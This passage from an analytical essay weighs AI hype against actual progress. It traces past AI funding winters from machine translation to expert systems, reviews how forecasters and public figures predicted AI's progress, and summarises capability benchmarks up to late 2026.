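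80,000 Hours published a detailed correction in April 2026, eight months later. Its presenter, Wiblin, says the real finding points in "roughly the opposite direction". That is also an overstatement, because a few successes among about ten companies are weak evidence either way. He adds that over 90% of staff regularly used tools like ChatGPT for work. The report's text says only that workers from over 90% of the companies did, which could be true even if only a few workers at each company used them. A chart in the report contains the same error.

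Even an accurate failure rate would need a baseline. Goedecke claims that about 95% of difficult corporate software projects fail anyway. That figure needs as much scrutiny as NANDA's, but he is right that AI tools should be compared with other new software.

### Right about the product, wrong about the field

Technology companies kept spending on AI despite the disappointment. In the same week that technology shares fell, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Altman expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Kaymakci had put the big technology companies' capital spending at $364 billion a year. By April 2026, Fortune reported that they would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. This spending shows that the companies still believed in AI, but they could have been mistaken.

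Measured progress is better evidence. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the acceleration to April 2024. So progress had already sped up when people began to talk of a plateau. Progress continued in 2026. Planned Obsolescence reports that a METR researcher published forecasts in January and found within about two months that those for software engineering were much too cautious.

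The critics were right about the launch of GPT-5, and Altman's promise of an expert in every subject went well beyond the evidence. But GPT-5 was a better product than its reputation. It came first on a combined index of ten benchmarks, and Altman says in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* that revenue from developers who build on OpenAI's models roughly doubled within 48 hours. That is the company's own figure for two unusual days, but it suggests that many paying customers were less disappointed than people on Reddit.

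Some critics were also partly right about the field. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the abilities of single models were levelling off, so companies would increasingly combine several. Epoch AI's index shows that models without step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 points a year after September 2024, while the best models overall gained 14. Critics could reasonably say that the older approach was bringing smaller gains, but it was a mistake to assume that researchers had no other way to make progress.

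The long-term trend was a better standard for judging GPT-5 than Altman's promises, but it would have been a poor guide to later models. Doubling METR's revised time horizon for GPT-5 every 200 days gives about nine hours by May 2026. That month, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its test tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

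## How disappointment led to funding cuts before 2000

After several disappointments with AI before 2000, funders withdrew their money and researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence". A panel discussion at an American AI conference in 1984 popularised the term "AI winter" for such periods. By contrast, technology companies kept spending after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

### The warning of 1984

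Histories often trace a theory of AI winters to that conference. In this theory, researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* credits this warning to Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky of MIT, while other accounts name Schank and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon. But Minsky was not on the panel, and its transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), does not contain the theory.

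Drew McDermott, a Yale researcher who chaired the discussion, described a worst case that he thought unlikely. Within five years the military's AI programme would collapse, every start-up would fail and, in his words, "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and feared big business instead. He said large companies were filling their new AI groups with people who had hardly studied the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to be disappointed by the results and complain to the top of the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research.

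John McDermott, who had designed XCON, the best-known commercial AI program of the time, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that a customer who hoped for a brilliant system and got a useful one would still be better off, and would simply learn what to expect.

The four-step theory is therefore probably a later summary. We can still test it against events before and after 1984, and do the same for Schank's version, in which disappointed companies turn the government against AI.

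### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The story made the front page of *The New York Times*.

The program had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, and six rules, which Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its dictionary entry carried a code that made the program check the next item, usually the word's ending, and a code on that item determined which meaning to print. This worked well for the demonstration's 60 or so sentences because the team had chosen the sentences and written the codes to suit each other. In ordinary Russian, the next item often doesn't determine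 a word's meaning.

Most newspapers mentioned how small the experiment was. They also quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, as predicting that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three.

The American government paid for most of the research that followed. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The report's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* notes that the total was more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks that American research on machine translation received only about $12 million to $13 million, because the total includes computer equipment, conferences and ALPAC itself.

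John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired ALPAC, a committee of scientists that the three sponsors had requested in 1963. Two members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it, so the theory's first step, pessimism among researchers, fits this case well.

ALPAC found that the government didn't need more translation. Its main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month. Human translation was also cheaper than raw machine output for any document with more than 20 readers. ALPAC assumed that people took twice as long to read the raw output as a good human translation, and with that many readers the extra time was worth more than the translator's fee. Editing the output before delivery took so long that the Air Force's system needed 109 days to deliver a document. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect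 of useful machine translation".

ALPAC also printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and observed that the older sentences read better. The comparison was unfair because the newer systems were translating texts nobody had prepared for them, and two were still prototypes. But it does show how little the demonstration had revealed about how hard machine translation was.

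ALPAC's 1966 report ended most funding for machine translation for about a decade, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*. Some funding had ended earlier. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and projects at Harvard and two other universities had closed by 1964. By ALPAC's figures, Air Force support fell from $2 million in 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, although some of that drop may reflect purchases of equipment. A few projects outlasted the report, including one at the University of Texas that continued until 1975.

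ALPAC wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Another committee feared that readers would think the report opposed all such research, so Pierce added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Most people remembered only the verdict on translation. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about". Press pessimism doesn't seem to have caused the cuts, since the public learned mainly from the report itself that machine translation had failed.

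### Perceptrons and thinking machines

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, a computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 attempts. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". A version that could read and write was supposed to be ready in about a year, for $100,000.

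Rosenblatt's perceptron machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). It could learn to recognise simple patterns. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, it adjusts the weights.

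The limits that Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons* in 1969 hold whatever weights the network uses. For example, no perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can switch on when exactly one of them is 1 and stay off otherwise. If its weights are *a* and *b* and its threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t* for the perceptron to switch on for either input alone. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so *t* can't be negative. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron also switches on when both inputs are 1.

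A network with an extra layer can do this easily, but researchers had no good way to train one until the 1980s. Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but people took it as a judgement on all neural networks. Minsky also favoured a rival approach, which represented knowledge as symbols and rules and competed for the same military money. Neural networks disappeared from AI textbooks, but Haigh points out that related work continued in engineering schools under the name "pattern recognition".

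Researchers in symbolic AI made promises too. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He and Allen Newell published these predictions the following year. They had some reason for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. But these were known theorems in a small formal system. Ten years later, the best chess program could beat the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus but was still far weaker than the world champion.

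The missed deadlines did not lead to immediate cuts. Most of the money came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It gave most of this to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or a list of required results. Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell worked, became a major recipient by the 1970s, after their forecasts had failed.

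DARPA became stricter in the early 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues for promising too much, and then promising even more in their next proposal because they felt they couldn't promise less. In Daniel Crevier's history *AI*, Moravec said that some people at DARPA wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing. The promise-requirement cycle broke down because DARPA no longer accepted a new promise in place of a result.

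During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted defence money to research with a military purpose because many politicians worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The restriction would have hurt open-ended AI research even if the research had been going well.

DARPA's speech understanding project, which began in 1971, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of funding cuts. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the project's targets and recognised sentences made from about 1,000 words, partly because its designers had given it a lot of information about what a speaker might say. DARPA still ended the funding, which Crevier puts at $3 million a year for Carnegie Mellon's contract. McDermott and colleagues record that Ron Ohlander of DARPA was asked about this at the 1984 panel. He had not worked at the agency at the time, but said he had heard that it sacrificed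 the project to newer interests and left most of its AI programme intact. If he was right, DARPA could have cut the project without concluding that AI had failed.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's most important AI laboratory was in Edinburgh, where Donald Michie hoped to build robots with general intelligence. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field and published his review in 1973.

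Lighthill divided AI into three categories. He approved of category A, advanced automation for industry and other practical uses, and of category C, computer models of the brain and nervous system. Category B, for "bridge", was supposed to connect them, mainly by building robots. He thought B had achieved too little to connect A and C, and he expected those two to separate within 25 years.

Lighthill blamed many of AI's failures on the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at every step. There are then 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. A program that finds good plans in a tiny world may therefore be useless in a slightly larger one. Researchers got around this by giving their programs specific knowledge of each problem, but he thought these programs were no longer general.

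The Council printed several replies with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, defended the middle category as basic research worth doing for its own sake. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed collection of activities, but warned that it would be disastrous to stop all support. In a separate review, John McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He also thought Lighthill had missed AI's main purpose, which was to study how problems can be solved, whether by brains or machines. But McCarthy agreed that too many researchers reported getting a computer to do something new without explaining what they had learned about intelligence.

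McCarthy was right that Lighthill's categories left little room for AI as a science, but that didn't address the complaint about results. Michie's robot Freddy could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them, which was remarkable for 1973 but very far from a general-purpose robot.

Lighthill's arguments may have mattered less than the reason for the review. Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If so, the pessimism began with the Council, and the review gave it credibility. Haigh also cites the historian Jon Agar, who argues that because AI was loosely defined, researchers could present a narrow success as progress towards general intelligence, and Lighthill could criticise narrow projects for lacking it.

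The cuts badly damaged AI research in Britain, but it continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks, completed his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million plan for information technology that supported AI under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

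Standard histories describe a first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980, caused by Lighthill in Britain and DARPA in America. Haigh thinks it never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

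SIGART therefore grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. Other signs of health were the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and the growing use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books. Haigh argues that the standard account comes largely from people at a few elite laboratories, who lost their easy funding and later wrote the memoirs. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvy, 2018) likewise describes the first AI boom as the product of military research centres and three universities.

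These figures measure how many people were interested in AI, not how much funding they had. A researcher who loses a grant can still afford a society's membership fee. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded by American universities also grew by about 20% a year, from 2,388 in 1970–71 to 15,121 a decade later. SIGART may have grown mainly because there were many more young computer scientists, although its growth was still impressive compared with that of the whole society.

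Haigh is right that AI as a field did not shrink in the 1970s, and its new members would be hard to explain if research had stopped. The standard account is still right that British funding collapsed, that neural networks lost support and that DARPA attached more conditions to its money. TWiT, which interviewed Haigh, describes a funding "frost" at the leading American laboratories. Historians would need yearly totals of AI funding from all sources to settle how severe it was, and neither side provides them.

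### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system applies rules taken from a human specialist. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist and wrote down rules such as "if the order includes a disk drive, add a cable that fits it". They then tested the rules on real cases and corrected the ones that went wrong. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a system with a few hundred good rules could match a highly skilled professional.

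XCON, which worked out which components to include in each VAX computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), seemed to prove the point. Its first version had 480 rules. According to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, XCON reportedly shortened deliveries by months, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985, companies worldwide were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI.

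Governments joined in because they feared Japanese competition. In 1981 the Japanese government set aside about $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military products, including a self-driving vehicle. DARPA had spent $100 million on the initiative by 1985.

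DEC soon found that it needed other experts to maintain the systems that replaced its experts, and by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff for this work. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $6 million, still far less than the savings DEC claimed. Few companies had a problem as large or as well suited to expert systems as configuring VAX computers, and many couldn't find staff with the right skills. Haigh contrasts expert systems with relational databases, which also grew out of academic and industrial research and reached the market at about the same time. Companies such as Oracle made a fortune by turning databases into something almost every large firm could use.

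The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI's main programming language, Lisp, collapsed for a different reason. By 1987, ordinary workstations from companies like Sun could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and within a year an industry worth half a billion dollars had largely gone. Customers who switched to these workstations might still have been happy with the AI software.

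DARPA also began to withdraw from AI in 1987. Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely. The agency gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year and moved money into high-performance computing. Wider budget cuts and poor results both played a part. Speech recognition had gone well, though, and DARPA officials later said that a planning system used in the 1991 Gulf War had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its most ambitious goals.

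Much of Drew McDermott's worst case had come true, including the name changes. At the 1984 panel, a man from one of America's 50 largest companies said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI". In the 1990s, companies sold rule-based software as "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986 and did not start to recover until around 1999. Haigh disputes that there was an AI winter in the 1970s but fully accepts this one.

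Schank was partly right. Big companies did lose interest, and the press mattered little, as he had said. But DARPA had its own reasons for cutting back and would have done so without complaints from the companies' presidents.

Serious research continued through this winter too. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Graduate students and young researchers who depended on grants probably suffered most. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising. Researchers also became more willing to try methods based on probability and large amounts of data. A group at IBM had been improving speech recognition this way since the 1970s without calling it AI, and by the early 1990s statistical methods were replacing handwritten rules in much of the work on language.

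### What turned disappointment into cuts

The four cases differed in who paid, who judged the results and whether anybody was buying the technology:

| | Main funders | Formal review | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Three US agencies | ALPAC | Almost none |
| Early general AI in America | ARPA/DARPA | No decisive public one | Almost none |
| AI in Britain | Science Research Council | Lighthill | Almost none |
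| Expert systems | DARPA, Japan's government, many companies | None comparable | Many at first |

Disappointment did not always lead to funding cuts. ARPA kept funding Simon and Newell's university after their forecasts failed. Projects could also lose funding without disappointing results, as the speech project did after coming close to its targets.

Having few funders probably mattered most. If each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, a laboratory with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its funding that year. With five funders who decide independently, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But funders often don't decide independently. The three agencies that funded machine translation jointly requested a report, so they behaved much like one funder.

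Formal reviews gave officials a respectable reason to make cuts they were already inclined to make. ALPAC's sponsors had begun to withdraw before it reported, and Haigh's account of the Lighthill review suggests that the Council already knew what conclusion it wanted. Cuts didn't require a review, since expert systems lost their support without one. Reviews may have done more to prolong the cuts than to cause them, because anyone who later applied for funding had to argue against a famous report.

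Paying customers can sustain a technology after officials lose interest. Haigh argues that before the 1980s AI had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so researchers had to keep persuading a few rich sponsors that success was close. Expert systems did have customers, but most found them too much trouble to maintain.

These are only four cases, and people remember them because they ended in cuts. A better test would include technologies that had few funders and no customers but kept their funding. Nuclear fusion is an obvious candidate, since governments have paid for it for decades without getting a commercial power station. Its funders may have been more patient because they expected it to take a long time, whereas AI researchers had promised results within ten years.

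### Why 2025 was different

By August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed people, AI no longer depended on a few officials for funding. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh contrasts the AI of the twentieth century, which was mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the laboratory, with today's, which is mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used. People who found GPT-5 only slightly better than o3 could still use it for work, whereas a scientist who received a bad machine translation in 1964 might not have been able to use it at all.

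The MIT report on failed AI projects had some of the same effect on opinion as ALPAC, but its authors had no authority over anyone's budget. The biggest spenders were also competing with one another, and a company that cut back risked falling behind, much as American officials in 1983 feared falling behind Japan. GPT-5's results were also in line with the existing trend, so the companies had reason to expect that more spending would bring better models.

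The expert systems boom also had eager customers and competing governments, yet it lasted less than a decade. Customers sustain a technology only while they think it is worth the price, and they may leave for something cheaper even when the original product works, as they did with Lisp machines. Money for AI is again concentrated, this time in a handful of technology companies. These companies could lose patience together, as the three agencies did in the 1960s, but people who find AI useful would still be willing to pay for it.

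## How the predictions of enthusiasts and sceptics turned out

Writers who argue that nobody should believe AI researchers still cite Herbert Simon's forecasts from 1957. Enthusiasts cite things that critics said computers would never do. Both sets of examples may be accurate, but neither shows which side has predicted better.

A fair comparison requires choosing predictions without regard to how they turned out. One reasonable rule is to count only predictions that named an outcome and either a date or a test. "AI will change everything" and "machines will never truly understand" don't count, because no event could show either to be wrong.

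Famous failures are a misleading guide to which side predicted better. Suppose enthusiasts made 500 predictions and got 400 right, while sceptics made 500 and got 250 right. A sceptic could still fill a book with the enthusiasts' 100 mistakes, and readers wouldn't know how many successes it left out. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because the organisers write the questions beforehand, everyone answers the same ones, and nobody can drop an embarrassing answer. Individual predictions still show what kinds of mistakes people make.

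### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still want more radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

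This defence is partly right. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But radiologists still used the AI and made the decisions, and they also perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton's forecast about images was too early. He made a worse mistake when he drew a conclusion about jobs from it, because he ignored most of what radiologists do.

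Elon Musk told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Neither prediction came true by any usual definition. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that such an AI might arrive by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. "Probably" and "might" allow for some failures, but Musk has set later dates as the earlier ones passed. His 2022 prediction of AGI by 2029 is still open.

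In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but for the world's programmers as a whole the first forecast was clearly wrong. Google, a heavy user of AI, had put its share at well over 30% that spring, and few companies can have tripled theirs by September. In October Amodei said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The forecast would have been reasonable if he had limited it to them. METR's trials with programmers also found that the share of code AI writes doesn't show how much time it saves.

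### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, did much better with a blog post from August 2021. "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI one year at a time. Fifteen months before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo predicted that companies would turn huge language models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic. He also expected programmers to build larger systems out of many calls to such models.

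In *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, April 2025), Scott Alexander calls Kokotajlo's earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander was promoting Kokotajlo's next scenario, but he also lists errors in the earlier one. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that matched experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, in Alexander's view, didn't occur.

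Kokotajlo was too cautious about a technical milestone and overestimated AI's effect on politics. Three errors are too few to establish a pattern, but Hinton also did worse on social change than on technology. Kokotajlo's success is partly due to selection, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and we hear most about the one whose story held up. But he got many connected details right, which is harder to explain by luck than a single correct date.

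### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus began his March 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists. Marcus argued that deep learning was suitable only where the stakes were low and rough results were good enough. He also thought that making models larger might already be producing diminishing returns, and that researchers should combine neural networks with older AI methods based on symbols and explicit rules.

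The article only partly meets the test for inclusion. Marcus gave no date, and he hedged his claim about diminishing returns with "may" and "perhaps". But he did name some measures, writing that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense in models larger than GPT-3.

He was wrong about what would happen next with reasoning. GPT-4, released a year later, had a far longer time horizon than GPT-3, and reasoning models have since gone much further. He was closer to right about truthfulness, since language models kept inventing facts for years. In December 2022 he also predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts and would not be AGI, and both predictions came true.

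Marcus argued in 2025 that newer models had vindicated his proposal to combine neural networks with symbols, because they can run code while they work on a problem. He has a point about the tools, since code follows explicit rules, as does Lean, a proof assistant that has helped AI produce some of its best mathematics. But a neural network determines when to use these tools and writes the code or the proof. Marcus had presented the combination as a way past the limits of deep learning, whereas the newer models look more like deep learning systems that have learned to use software.

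### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament asked participants the same questions and recorded their answers before anyone knew the outcomes. It ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion and made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

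By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about AI's results on particular tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge), QuALITY (reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

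| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so the olympiad result alone would prove little. But both groups' forecasts were too low on all four tests. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' answers would have given this combination of results a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' answers about 1 in 500. But all four questions depended on how quickly language models would improve. Someone who misjudged that would naturally be wrong on all four, so the table is better evidence of one big mistake than of four separate ones.

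The forecasters expected too much progress on green energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

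Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend, and even the median forecasts did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits simple methods.

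In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that the forecasting record favours enthusiasts, partly by comparing the superforecasters' 2.3% answer to the olympiad question with the success of "What 2026 Looks Like". The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a whole group's worst answer against one enthusiast's best work. The superforecasters were also generalists whose usual caution served them badly on this subject, rather than campaigners against AI hype.

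The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, so the tournament doesn't show whom to trust about the distant future. The question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists may help more. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What AI could do by late 2026

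Any scepticism about AI now has to be consistent with what AI has already done. Two tests that were very hard when they came out show how quickly the evidence has changed:

| Test | Best score at launch | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | under 1% (March 2026) | 30.2% | 79% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% | 41.3% |

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the July score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the November score. Also in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a harness adapted for OpenAI's models.

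The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that freelancers have already done for pay, such as product designs and animated videos, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for a newer model, more than sixteen times the best score of thirteen months earlier, though it still fell short of the professional standard on almost three projects in five. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

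*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that METR's time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Williams puts the doubling time since 2024 at three to four months, citing the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Two recent checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. The doublings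 along METR's smooth trend line were therefore not all equally impressive, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A single horizon is also easy to misread. METR reports that on tasks that take people about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. An employee who already knows the work could finish much sooner, so a two-hour horizon represents less than two hours of that employee's time.

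The most striking result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number.

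Alpöge said he had found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude". The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

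In August, Anthropic described an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related result. The problem was solved three months later, though not by Claude alone, since Alpöge also had a part in the proof. Mathematicians still have to work out and explain the ideas in it. But the claim that AI only repeats its training data can't explain the result, because there was no earlier proof to repeat.

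### The AI effect

People often stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the joke that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force. Speech recognition was once a central problem in AI, but most people now think of it as a phone feature.

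When a machine passes a test, sceptics often decide that the test didn't measure intelligence after all. Enthusiasts call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is, but a machine's success can also reveal that a test was bad. Many people had assumed that a computer would need something like general intelligence to play championship chess. Deep Blue did it by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Sceptics who concluded that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence were being reasonable, as long as they didn't also deny that Deep Blue was very good at chess.

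The date of an objection to a test is a good clue to whether someone is correcting the test or making excuses. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass Alan Turing's conversation test without being intelligent, for instance by looking up its replies in an enormous list. Anyone who agreed with Block before ChatGPT could still agree with him afterwards without changing their standard, whereas a critic who accepted Turing's test until a machine passed it would need to justify the change.

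An objection raised after a model passes a test can still be right, but it should identify something specific that the test missed. It should also apply to people. If a model's exam result doesn't count because the model had practised on similar questions, the result of a student who did the same may not count either. The critic should also say what result would change their mind and admit what the test did show.

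ARC Prize has replaced its benchmark twice as scores rose, in line with a rule that its co-founder François Chollet announced in advance. He said in 2024 that AGI would have arrived when nobody could invent tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Making new tests applies that rule, though it could look like changing the standard. A weakness of the rule is that someone might keep finding odd little tasks of this kind long after AI could do everything important.

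Enthusiasts also revise the terms of their predictions, usually in ways that make them easier to meet. Musk replaced an expired date with a new one, and Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived "for certain tasks". As with sceptics, the questions are whether they changed the definition before or after they saw the result, and whether they would have accepted the new definition from somebody who disagreed with them.

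### Scepticism about speed and scale

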